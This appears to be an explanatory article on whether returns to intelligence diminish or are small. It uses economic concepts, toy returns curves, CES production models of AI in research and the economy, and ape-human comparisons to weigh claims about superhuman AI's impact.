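# Diminishing Marginal Returns and Small Total Returns to Intelligence

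## What "diminishing returns" and "small returns" to intelligence mean

The returns to intelligence are the gains in some outcome, such as correct diagnoses, scientific discoveries or money earned, that come from better thinking. Two claims about these returns recur in a long dispute about how much power very intelligent machines could have. One is that the returns diminish, meaning that each additional unit of intelligence adds less than the one before. The other is that the returns are small, meaning that intelligence as a whole gives little power over what happens.

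Suppose a trainee doctor misreads 40 of every 100 scans, and each step up in skill halves the errors, to 20, then 10, then 5. The steps prevent 20, 10 and 5 errors, so the marginal returns diminish. Together they prevent 35 of the 40 errors, so the total return is large. Returns can also be small without diminishing. People call about half of fair coin tosses correctly however intelligent or well trained they are, so the return to intelligence is zero at every level.

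Writers on AI often use one name for both claims. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith (2026) discusses the hypothesis that intelligence has diminishing returns and quotes several people in support of it. The AI researcher François Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which makes little visible difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Smith also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Chollet's remark is mainly about the shape of the returns curve near its top. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about how much room there is for improvement above the human level on one kind of task, and it could be true whatever the shape of the curve below that level.

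### The terms

Economists long ago developed terms for describing the returns to inputs such as labour. Martin Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, takes a firm with several inputs, fixes all but one, and calls the relation between that input and the firm's output a total product function. Replacing labour with intelligence gives a curve with intelligence on the horizontal axis and some outcome on the vertical axis, with data, tools, time and permission held fixed.

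The *marginal return* is what one more unit of intelligence adds to the outcome from a given level, which is the slope of the curve at that point. The *total return* is the difference in outcome between a stated starting level, the *baseline*, and another level. The *average return* is the total return divided by the number of units between the two levels. Students often confuse the average with the marginal, and Macmillan's *6.2 Production in the Short Run*, a textbook section, warns against this. For example, an eleventh cook in a crowded kitchen may add no meals, even if the kitchen still averages forty meals per cook.

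The *ceiling* is the best outcome that any amount of intelligence could reach with other things fixed. *Headroom* is the gain still available above the human level. In the coin example, the ceiling is predicting half the tosses correctly, which people already do, so there is no headroom.

*Power* is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes in the world, including against opposition, which differs from scoring well on a test. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode, Kapoor argues that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they wield power in the real world. When there is opposition, a small difference in ability can have a large effect on outcomes. For example, a runner who is only one per cent faster than every rival wins most of the races.

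All these terms need a stated outcome, and the choice of outcome can change whether returns count as diminishing or small. For example, someone who gets each step of a job right 99 per cent of the time can complete about ten steps before the chance of having made no mistakes drops to 90 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, they can complete about a hundred. Their accuracy per step has risen by 0.9 percentage points, but the length of job they can finish with a 90 per cent chance of no mistakes has grown tenfold.

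Choosing a unit for intelligence is harder, because intelligence has no natural unit comparable to the metre. A researcher can stretch or squeeze the scale until almost any rising curve becomes a straight line, and the diminishing returns disappear. A claim that returns diminish therefore depends on the measure of intelligence used, such as test points, brain volume, years of schooling or computing power. The total return between two particular minds doesn't depend on the scale, because renumbering the scale between a chimpanzee and a person doesn't change either of them or what they can do.

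### Ten steps that shrink and ten that do not

The two claims are independent, as a simple example shows. Suppose intelligence rises in ten equal steps. In the first case, the first step adds 10 points to some outcome and each later step adds 10% less than the one before, so the gains are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, down to about 3.9. They total about 65 points. In the second case, every step adds 1 point, for a total of 10. Returns diminish only in the first case, yet its total is more than six times as large, and even its smallest step adds nearly four times as much as any step in the second.

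Returns are "large" or "small" only relative to some standard, so suppose that a project succeeds at 50 points and fails below that. The shrinking series reaches 50 points on its seventh step. Multiplying or dividing the steps by ten gives the other two cases.

| | Large total (50 or more) | Small total (under 50) |
|---|---|---|
| **Returns diminish** | 10, 9, 8.1 … 3.9; total about 65 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 … 0.39; total about 6.5 |
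| **Returns do not diminish** | ten steps of 10; total 100 | ten steps of 1; total 10 |

Whether returns diminish therefore doesn't determine whether further gains are small. The current slope and the number of steps still to come would together determine the size of those gains, or at least limit it. In the shrinking series, the tenth step added about 3.9, so the next ten steps must add less than 39 in total. They add about 23. An argument from diminishing returns to small further gains can be sound, but only if the slope is already low and the better mind is not a great many steps away.

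Diminishing returns also do not imply a ceiling. The shrinking series has one, because its sum approaches 100 and never passes it. But if the nth step is 10 divided by n (10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on), the steps also shrink forever, yet their sum slowly grows past any number.

Returns to computing have diminished but are still large in total. In November 2024, a commenter under the name Gwern replied to Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, pointing out that returns in AI had diminished from the start and that developers had used the measured decline to plan their models. Gwern also applied the point to computing in general. The moon landings took less computation than a browser now uses to animate a tab icon, yet computers matter far more to the world today than they did then.

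Gwern's example concerns the returns to computing power, which are separate from the returns to intelligence. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) make a similar point about training, where the marginal gains in a model's performance fall substantially as developers use more computing power. How much a given gain in ability changes the world is a separate relationship. Large effects on the world could make up for the diminishing gains from training, while small effects could further reduce the overall return to computing power.

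### Water and diamonds

Economics had a similar confusion between slope and total, which took about a century to clear up. In *Of the Origin and Use of Money*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has almost no use but buys a great deal. He only wanted to distinguish two senses of the word "value", value in use and value in exchange. According to Conversable Economist's *Thoughts on the Diamond-Water Paradox* (2013), which draws on work by Michael White, Smith did not regard the contrast as a paradox. Later economists treated it as a blunder, and Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook made it a standard classroom puzzle about why water, a necessity, is cheap while diamonds, which are ornaments, are expensive.

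The answer came with the idea of marginal utility, the benefit from one more unit of a good. Jevons in Manchester, Carl Menger in Vienna and Léon Walras in Lausanne reached it independently, according to Econlib's *William Stanley Jevons*. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), Jevons explained it with a day's food divided into ten equal parts. A person who loses one tenth hardly suffers. Losing a second tenth leaves a distinct want, losing a third does real injury, and further losses eventually bring the person to the edge of starvation. Each added tenth therefore brings less benefit than the one before it, even though the food as a whole keeps the person alive.

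Jevons drew this as a curve and stressed that the two quantities differ in kind. The benefit of the latest small addition is the height of the curve at one point, and the benefit of the whole is the area under the curve. (On a graph of the total itself, as in the definitions above, they are the slope and the height.) A quart of water a day keeps a person alive, and several gallons are enough for cooking and washing. Beyond that, more water hardly matters or is even a nuisance. People who have plenty of water therefore put almost no value on a little more, even though they enjoy nearly all of its enormous benefit every day. Price depends on the value of that little more, so water is cheap. Diamonds are scarce, so one more still sells for a great deal.

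If further intelligence adds little, it doesn't follow that intelligence as a whole does little, just as the low price of a litre of water doesn't show that water has little total value. Jevons noted that one can know the height of the curve at a point, which is the value of a small addition, without knowing the area under it, which is the total value. This hardly matters for trade, because buyers and sellers deal in small additions near the amounts they already have. But claims about machines far more intelligent than people concern a long stretch of the curve for intelligence that nobody has yet observed.

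Jevons thought that people's appetites for food and drink can be satisfied, but that their desire for "articles of taste, science, or curiosity" has hardly any limit. How fast returns fall varies from one thing to another, and for intelligence we need evidence from each task to determine it.

### From which baseline?

The total return to a resource, measured from having none of it, can be huge even when more of it would add almost nothing. Water is an example, since someone who already has plenty gains almost nothing from more.

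The shrinking series has a ceiling of 100 points. If people are at the fifth step, they have gained about 41 points and could still gain another 59. If they are at the thirtieth, they have gained about 96, and a perfect mind could add only 4 more. Both cases have the same diminishing returns and the same vast total gain from bottom to top, and they differ only in where people are on the curve.

So the gain from ape to human and the gain from human to some better mind are separate totals with separate baselines, and evidence for one is at best indirect evidence for the other. Humans build cities and decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, which suggests that the total from a chimpanzee baseline is large, though part of it comes from knowledge that people share and accumulate, and not only from individual ability. We can't tell from this whether people stand at the fifth step or the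 thirtieth. Noah Smith makes this distinction on Noahpinion, where he grants that machines may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

The relevant baseline in arguments about AI is human performance, but "human" could mean one person with a pencil, the best living expert, or an organisation full of experts with computers. The higher the baseline, the less room there is to improve on it. For their prediction about forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor chose a high baseline of trained people, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. A machine could beat nearly every individual forecaster by a wide margin without disproving that prediction.

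### Quality, speed and number of minds

The word "intelligence" covers several things that can vary separately. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, popularized the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and the economist Benjamin Jones opens a conference paper with it. The essay describes a powerful AI by its quality of thought, its speed and its number of copies: it would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, work at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed and run as millions of copies. Amodei reserves the word "intelligence" for general problem-solving ability, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, and notes that researchers disagree on whether this is one ability or a collection.

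In the terms defined above, intelligence means only the quality of thought, or how good a mind's conclusions and plans are given a fixed amount of time and information. It doesn't include speed, which is how quickly a mind reaches those conclusions and plans, or number, which is how many such minds are at work.

Speed, number and quality help with different jobs. A mind that is as good as an expert's but a hundred times faster could do the expert's 1,000-hour calculation in 10 hours. A thousand copies at ordinary speed could do a thousand such calculations in the time one expert needs for one, but they could not shorten a single calculation in which every line depends on the line before. Some ideas would never occur to an ordinary mind, however long it worked. Speed can still make up for some lack of quality, since chess players find better moves when they have longer to think. Number does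 so less reliably. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

The choice of meaning matters because the returns to quality could be small while the returns to speed or number are large. Noah Smith argues for roughly this possibility on Noahpinion. The supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, whereas a firm that wants more machine minds can build another data centre. One of his examples is refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate cheaply. Chinese refiners have spent four decades accumulating small tricks that nobody has fully written down. Smith suggests that a rival could fit its plant and workers with sensors, have AI analyse the recordings, and test one small improvement after another. The AI would need to process a lot of data quickly, but it would not need to be cleverer than the engineers.

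If that is right, a person could accept everything Chollet says about the nearly round ball and still expect AI to transform industry. AI could also transform industry without showing that Chollet is wrong. If a million machine copies, each about as good as a competent engineer, doubled a country's output, that would be strong evidence of what a million extra engineers can do, but almost no evidence of what a mind better than any engineer would add.

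## Mathematical models of what more intelligence adds

To estimate what a mind better than any engineer would add, we have to extend a returns curve beyond the range people have observed. Simple models show how much two extensions of the same data can differ and which assumptions cause the difference, but they can't supply the missing observations.

### Two curves that agree at the human level

Suppose a laboratory produces some number of useful results a year, and that this number depends on the intelligence of its staff, x, on a scale that puts humans at 4. Here are two possible returns curves:

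L(x) = 20 + 4 ln(x/4)

S(x) = 20 + 4(1 − 4/x)

The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount every time x doubles. A human laboratory produces 20 results on either curve. The slopes are 4/x for L and 16/x² for S. Both equal 1 at the human level, so slightly better staff would raise output at the same rate on either curve. Both curves have diminishing returns because their slopes fall as x rises.

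| Intelligence, x | Results on L | Results on S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | 8.0 |
| 4 (human) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| 40 | 29.2 | 23.6 |
| 400 | 38.4 | 24.0 |
| 4,000 | 47.6 | 24.0 |

On L, every tenfold rise in intelligence adds another 9.2 results without limit, while output on S never passes 24. Someone who knows the exact level and slope at the human point therefore still can't tell how much further output can rise.

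The size of past gains doesn't determine the size of future gains either. Between x = 1 and x = 4, output rises by 12 results on S and by only about 5.5 on L, yet output on S can rise little further.

Comparing people does little to show which curve is right, because people differ so little on this scale. Staff 10 per cent above the human average would produce 20.38 results on L and 20.36 on S, a difference too small for any real laboratory to detect. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, one commenter points out that any smooth curve looks straight from close enough, and suggests that this is why many people expect steady returns. The commenter also claims that the curve will bend too far out to matter. This is a separate assumption, and it is false for both curves here. If the slope stayed at 1, doubling human intelligence would add 4 results,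 but it adds only 2.8 on L and 2 on S.

Near the human point, the curves differ in how fast their slopes fall. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses a standard measure of this, the rate at which the slope falls divided by the slope. At x = 4, the measure is 0.25 for L and 0.5 for S. The measure matters in the paper's model of workers who use an AI tool that sometimes fails. In that model, a more proficient tool can lower productivity if marginal returns fall at an increasing rate, but raises it if they fall at a decreasing rate.

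Even this measure would have to be very precise, because a small error in how quickly returns diminish could change the estimate of headroom from modest to unlimited. On L, each 1 per cent of extra intelligence lowers the slope by about 1 per cent, and on S by about 2 per cent. Other curves can pass through the same human point with the same slope of 1. If the slope of such a curve falls by 1.5 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra intelligence, the headroom is 8 results. At 1.1 per cent it is 40, and at 1 per cent or less there is no limit.

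### Returns that rise before they fall

Returns need not diminish from the start. A student of a foreign language gains little from the first hundred words, a great deal from the words that make conversation possible, and little again from rare ones. A curve like this has the shape of a stretched letter S. Here is an example with six equal steps of intelligence:

| Step | Added by this step (marginal) | Total so far | Average per step |
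|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 31 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 41 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 5 | 46 | 7.7 |

The marginal return peaks at the fourth step, but the average return peaks at the fifth. The fifth step adds 10 points, half as much as the fourth, but this is still above the previous average of 7.8, so the average rises. The sixth step adds 5, which is below the average and lowers it. Someone who tracked only the average would therefore notice the diminishing returns one step late.

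Someone who has seen only the first two steps would probably conclude that intelligence does very little, although 43 of the 46 points are still to come. Returns diminish after the fourth step, but another 15 points remain. If humans are on the lower part of such a curve for some task, small gains from intelligence so far are no evidence that later gains will be small.

### Renumbering the scale

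Intelligence has no natural unit, so we can redraw these curves on other scales. Curve L shows diminishing returns when a human is at x = 4 and a machine is at x = 400. If we instead measure intelligence by u = ln(x/4), the human is at 0, the machine is at about 4.6, and the curve becomes the straight line 20 + 4u, so returns are constant. If we use w = √u, the human stays at 0, the machine is at about 2.1, and the curve becomes 20 + 4w², so returns increase. On all three scales, the human laboratory produces 20 results and the machine laboratory produces 38.4.

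Curve S also becomes a straight line when plotted against v = 1 − 4/x instead of x. Its ceiling is still 24, because no mind reaches v = 1.

The choice of scale also makes phrases like "ten times human intelligence" hard to interpret. In another forum discussion, *Then what does "10x average adult human intelligence" mean?*, a commenter compares the phrase with "a 10x software engineer", which people take to mean one who is ten times as productive. Ten times the human x and ten times the human output describe very different machines. On curve L, a mind with ten times the human x produces 29.2 results, less than 1.5 times as many as a human laboratory. A mind with ten times the human output would need an x of about 10²⁰ on that curve, and could not exist on curve S.

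Some decisions don't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman considers an AI project that can either improve its own algorithms or earn money to buy hardware. The AI's intelligence depends on the product of software and hardware, each raised to some power. The best split of effort depends only on the two powers, and if they are equal, the project should divide its effort equally. The best split is the same whether intelligence is the product itself, its logarithm or any other quantity that rises with it.

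Economists mostly avoid the problem by measuring the amount of thinking done rather than the intelligence of the thinker. Problems solved per hour, or per dollar, have a natural zero, so doubling them has a clear meaning. Economists can then ask how much additional thinking adds when everything else stays the same.

### Intelligence alongside other inputs

A brilliant surgeon with no operating theatre saves few patients. Inputs that need each other in this way are complements, and when one of them is scarce it becomes a bottleneck. The usual way to model them is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For an intelligence input I and a physical input P, output Y is

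Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The function is a kind of average. It raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average with weight τ on the physical input, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. When ρ is 1, this is the ordinary weighted average, and enough of one input can fully make up for a lack of the other. As ρ falls, the smaller input counts for more. The function approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when ρ is −1, and approaches the smaller of the two inputs as ρ falls without limit. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other and is below 1 when the inputs are complements.

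*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of a firm with 10 units of technology and 10 units of human work, where an AI upgrade doubles the technology's efficiency. The table weights the two inputs equally and extends the efficiency gain far beyond a doubling.

| Technology (human work stays at 10) | Output, ρ = −1 | Output, ρ = 0 | Output, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
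| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 100 | 434 |
| Unlimited | 20 | no limit | no limit |

Returns to technology diminish in all three columns. In the first column, they fall to zero. In the last, an extra unit of technology adds 0.5 at the start and never less than about 0.42. After one doubling, the three outputs are within 1.5 units of each other, and a firm might struggle to tell from ordinary accounts which column describes it. By 1,000 units, output in the last column is about 22 times output in the first.

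### A ceiling set by the physical world

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply this function to the whole economy. They wanted to restate the disagreement between AI researchers and economists as one about measurable parameters. They divide the economy into a physical sector, which contains whatever acts directly on the world, such as arms, excavators, classrooms and the people who have to be in them, and an intelligence sector, which contains the work that people or machines could do remotely. For example, producing a meal takes both a cook and a recipe, and improving the recipe helps only up to a point.

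Kording and Marinescu assume that the two sectors are complements, so ρ is negative. A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. When ρ is −1, for example, I^ρ is 1/I. As intelligence grows, its term in the formula approaches zero and output approaches the finite value τ^(1/ρ) × P. Each further unit of intelligence then adds almost nothing. They call this intelligence saturation and cite evidence on earnings and productivity as consistent with it.

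A finite limit can still be very high. Kording and Marinescu set τ at 0.20 and try three values of ρ in their simulations. Putting those values into the formula gives the limits below, as multiples of output when the two sectors are equal.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times the intelligence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| −0.67 | 0.6 | 10.4 | about 11 |
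| −0.1 | 0.9 | 163 | about 9.8 million |

In every row, output approaches a limit as intelligence increases. With ρ at −1, a thousandfold increase in intelligence brings output almost to its limit, so further increases would add very little. With ρ at −0.1, the same increase multiplies output by 163, and output is still far below its limit. Kording and Marinescu conclude that the rapid growth of AI "does not fundamentally alter the overall dynamics of growth". That would follow if the limit were low, but complementarity alone guarantees only that the limit is finite.

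The limits depend heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured for these two sectors, as Kording and Marinescu acknowledge. They borrow an elasticity of 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The analogy is loose, since much factory labour is physical. They chose the value of τ for illustration. Lowering it to 0.10 raises the middle limit from about 11 to about 31, and raising it to 0.35 cuts the limit to about 5. Income shares are easier to observe than τ. If the physical sector now received half of all income, the limit with ρ at −0.67 would be 2.8 times present output.

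In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) assume even stronger bottlenecks. Every task in their model is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. The published estimates they cite, about 0.3 to 0.7, are for capital and labour. They treat these as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also switch a task from workers to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to exchange than tasks are. Using 0.3 in Kording and Marinescu's formula, with τ still at 0.20, would lower the limit to about 2.

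Kording and Marinescu also allow for diminishing returns at an earlier stage, where computing power turns into intelligence. Once machines do all the intelligence tasks, doubling AI capital (computing power combined with software efficiency) raises the intelligence sector's output by about 92 per cent in their baseline and about 52 per cent in their most pessimistic case. Diminishing returns at this stage slow the approach to the limit but don't change the limit. Someone who observed only that more computing power was adding less and less to the economy could not tell which stage was responsible.

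The ceiling also depends on how much the physical inputs can do, which the model holds fixed. If better thinking let the same steel, energy and workers do twice as much, the ceiling would double. Much of past growth came about this way. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) compares the five or six months a covered wagon took from Illinois to California with the five hours or less a jet takes. He attributes most of the rise in living standards since 1870 to new ways of doing things, rather than to doing more of what people already knew how to do. How far intelligence could raise the ceiling therefore depends on how much it speeds up invention.

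### Research as a set of tasks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, gathering data, running experiments and writing up the findings. People can do all of the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as computers, can do some. The rate of progress is a CES average of the work done on all the tasks. The bottleneck parameter, θ, plays the same role as ρ above.

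Jones models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget to make progress as fast as possible. It gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. Jones uses "machine intelligence" to mean a machine's productivity at its tasks, so his results do not separate the effect of cleverer machines from that of faster ones. Cheap copies also help because they get more done per dollar.

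A small rise in machine productivity, such as 1 per cent, speeds up research by that percentage times the machines' share of research spending, which laboratories can observe. In American and international statistics, labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which leaves a third for everything else, so a 1 per cent improvement in machines speeds up research by about 0.33 per cent. This elasticity cannot exceed 1, and it falls as machines improve, because in this model better machines take up a smaller share of the budget.

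For a large improvement, suppose θ is −1, which makes progress a harmonic average. The delays from different tasks then add up, like those in the stages of a journey. When the budget is divided in the best way, the machines' tasks account for a third of both the spending and the total delay. If machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, their third of the delay disappears, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.5. Their third of the budget also becomes available for the other tasks, which speeds up research by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25.

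Unlimited machine intelligence, applied to every task that machines now do, would slightly more than double the rate of progress. This figure overstates AI's effect, because the non-labour third includes buildings, materials and telescopes. If AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks, the rate of progress would rise by a factor of at most 1.44.

The result changes a lot if machines also take over tasks that people do now. The table uses Jones's formula with θ = −1 and assumes that a third of spending goes to machines and that machines already do half of all research tasks. The columns show how many times more productive machines become.

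| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | No change | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Making machines more able, or having them do more kinds of research tasks, adds fairly little to progress on its own. Progress would double if machines of today's average quality took over 90 per cent of human research tasks, and would about double if machines had unlimited ability but kept to their present tasks. Both changes together would multiply progress by 225. Jones counts AI as transformative if it increases progress tenfold, and finds that machines would have to take over roughly half of the human research tasks to do this, however good they were at the tasks they did.

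Returns to machine intelligence diminish in all three cases, with the elasticity falling towards zero, but the total return ranges from roughly a doubling to 225 times. With no further automation, the elasticity starts at 0.33 and falls to about 0.05 once machines are 100 times as productive. With 90 per cent automation, it starts at about 0.90, falls to 0.49 by the same point, and continues to fall.

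Whether even the lowest of Jones's limits, a factor of 1.44, is small depends on the outcome, because the factor applies to a rate of progress, and rates compound. Jones considers a case in which AI raises annual productivity growth by about this factor, from 1.8 per cent to 2.6 per cent. After 150 years at the higher rate, the standard of living would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. However, the formula gives only the initial jump in the rate. For outcomes that grow by a steady percentage, such as income per person, Jones expects the longer-run effect to be weaker, because each further percentage gain gets harder to find as a field advances.

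### Which numbers economists have measured

Only two of the numbers behind these results come from data.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' share of research spending | one third | Estimated from research spending statistics, though it includes buildings and materials |
| Bottleneck parameter, θ | −1 | Estimated for the median research field, from differences between people |
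| Share of research tasks that machines already do | one half | Assumed |
| Share of human tasks that machines take over | none, 25% or 90% | Assumed |
| Improvement in machines | up to unlimited | Assumed |
| Wages and machine prices | fixed | Assumed |
| Present state of the field | fixed | Assumed, so the results are short-run |

The estimate of θ comes from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019), which studied how the citation impact of teams depends on that of their members. According to Jones, the study analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found θ below zero in all of them. That is good evidence that a weak member holds back a research team. Applying the estimate to machines also requires assuming that unequal tasks combine like unequal colleagues, and that a relationship found among human scientists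 holds for machines with no limit on their ability. The curves L and S showed how large an error the second assumption can produce.

Jones gives informal reasons to think θ is well below zero. If failure at one task ruins the whole project, as a missing engine ruins a rocket, θ can't be above zero. It also seems unlikely to be close to zero, because some research tasks have already improved enormously without much effect on research overall. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics doesn't seem to advance ten times faster than it used to. Jones admits in his 2026 talk that it's hard to know how to measure this.

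An error in θ would change some limits much more than others. If θ were −0.5, the three limits of 2.25, 4 and 225 would become about 3.4, 8 and 3,375. Under the strictest bottlenecks, where progress depends entirely on the least-supplied task, they would be 1.5, 2 and 15. So unless bottlenecks are very weak, unlimited intelligence that stays within the machines' present tasks gives a single-digit multiple. For larger multiples, the share of tasks that machines take over matters at least as much as θ. That share is an assumption in the table, and it differs between fields. Jones expects very large gains where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics, and modest ones where experiments take up much of it, as in drug development.

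AI itself may also change the share. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that firms have strong reasons to aim their inventions at whatever is holding them back, whereas in Charles Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas raise productivity on all tasks in a fixed pattern. Benjamin Jones's formula suggests that if machines grew 100 times as productive at their present tasks and took over no others, the tasks left to people would absorb about 95 per cent of research spending, so automating them would save a great deal of money. Coey also doubts that parameters fitted to more than 40 years of data will stay the same, because AI may change how easily researchers find and recombine earlier work.

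People have long had an incentive to remove bottlenecks, though, and have often failed. Jones points out that a restaurant meal today takes much the same cooks, waiters and kitchen equipment as it did fifty years ago, despite the rewards for anyone who could make it radically cheaper. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions to a model is far easier than building them. Similar disputes arise over AI that improves AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the CES function to computing power and cognitive labour, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data and human work as possible bottlenecks.

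## Comparing species: what intelligence gave humans

People who expect a great deal from superhuman machines often point to the gap between humans and other apes. The two lineages split about 6 million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, yet only humans have reached the Moon.

### How large the gap is

Human brains are roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains, according to *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), a study that gave apes and young children the same tests. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a paper on whether intelligence can keep improving itself, puts human brains at about four times the size of chimpanzee brains.

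The difference in neurons is smaller. The human brain has about 86 billion, including 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and thought, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives about 8 billion for the chimpanzee cortex. The figure for the human cortex is uncertain, because averages from the studies in the review range from 10 to 21 billion. The prefrontal part, which is important for planning, also makes up more of the cortex in humans, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*.

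| | Chimpanzees | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size (chimpanzee = 1) | 1 | 3 to 4 |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | about 8 billion | about 16 billion |
| Prefrontal share of the cortex | 17% | nearly 30% |
| Individuals alive today | a few hundred thousand at most | about 8 billion |

So people have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees and outnumber them by more than ten thousand to one.

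Biologists also compare species by biomass, the total mass of their living tissue, which they often measure in carbon. *Statistics to open your eyes* (Kull, 2019) quotes a 2018 estimate of about 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon for humans, 0.1 for livestock and 0.007 for wild mammals. On these figures, humans make up about 36 per cent of mammal biomass, and humans and livestock together make up about 96 per cent. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts the combined share at 95 per cent.

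Perhaps 5 million people were alive just before farming began. At today's average weight, their biomass would have been about 0.00004 gigatonnes of carbon, less than 1 per cent of that of the wild mammals alive today. Wild mammals were also far more plentiful then. The biomass of wild land mammals has fallen by 85 per cent since about 50,000 years ago, according to Mongabay's *Biomass study finds people are wiping out wild mammals* (2018).

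Biomass is only a rough measure of power. Livestock outweigh people but control nothing, and there are so many of them because people breed them.

All these figures describe the total return to intelligence from an ape baseline to the human level. They don't show the marginal return at the human level, where any more intelligent mind would start.

Even the average return is hard to state, because researchers disagree about what changed between ape and human. Yudkowsky thinks it was mostly the brain's algorithms, or how it processes information. He argues that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so the change would have taken much less time if size had been enough. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain whose superior abilities might simply reflect its number of neurons. If so, having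 two or three times as many neurons produced the whole gap, whereas neuron counts leave out most of the improvement if Yudkowsky is right.

### What the growth of the brain implies

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to infer the slope of returns to intelligence from how the brain grew. The human brain has about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system, for example. Yudkowsky argues that in a species near evolutionary equilibrium, one more unit of energy should add about the same amount to reproductive success wherever the body uses it. If it added more in the immune system, natural selection would favour smaller brains and stronger immune systems until the two returns were equal.

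Suppose that a mutation improves the brain's wiring, so that the same thinking takes 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should shrink the brain and free the energy for other uses, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough uses more efficient light bulbs to lower the electricity bill. But if more thinking is still valuable, reducing the energy it takes can favour a bigger brain. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Because the brains of hominids (here, humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) grew, Yudkowsky infers that the marginal fitness returns to better thinking and larger brains were still substantial.

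A simple model shows what this inference would imply about the slope. Let n be the size of the brain and a its efficiency, so that it does an amount of thinking x = an. Thinking brings a fitness benefit B(x), and each unit of brain costs c. Selection then favours the size at which one more unit of brain is just worth its cost:

a × B′(an) = c

Here B′ is the slope of the benefit curve. If efficiency doubles while the cost stays the same, the brain should change in size until the slope has halved. The table shows the result for three rates at which the slope might fall, including those of curves L and S from the previous section.

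| Fall in the slope for each 1% of extra thinking | Thinking after efficiency doubles | Brain size after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1% (as on curve L) | 2 times | unchanged |
| 2% (as on curve S) | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |

In this model, better wiring makes the brain grow only if the slope falls by less than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra thinking. A curve whose slope kept falling that slowly would have no ceiling. So if only the wiring had changed, the growth of hominid brains would be evidence against a curve like S, at least over the range that hominids covered.

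Yudkowsky also considers how long the changes took. If improvements had become much harder to find, the later stages of hominid evolution should have taken much longer. He puts the interval from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, to *Homo erectus* at 3.2 million years, and from *Homo erectus* to modern humans at 1.8 million. He acknowledges that the named fossils are arbitrary markers, but says that a graph of brain size against time is either straight or bends moderately upward.

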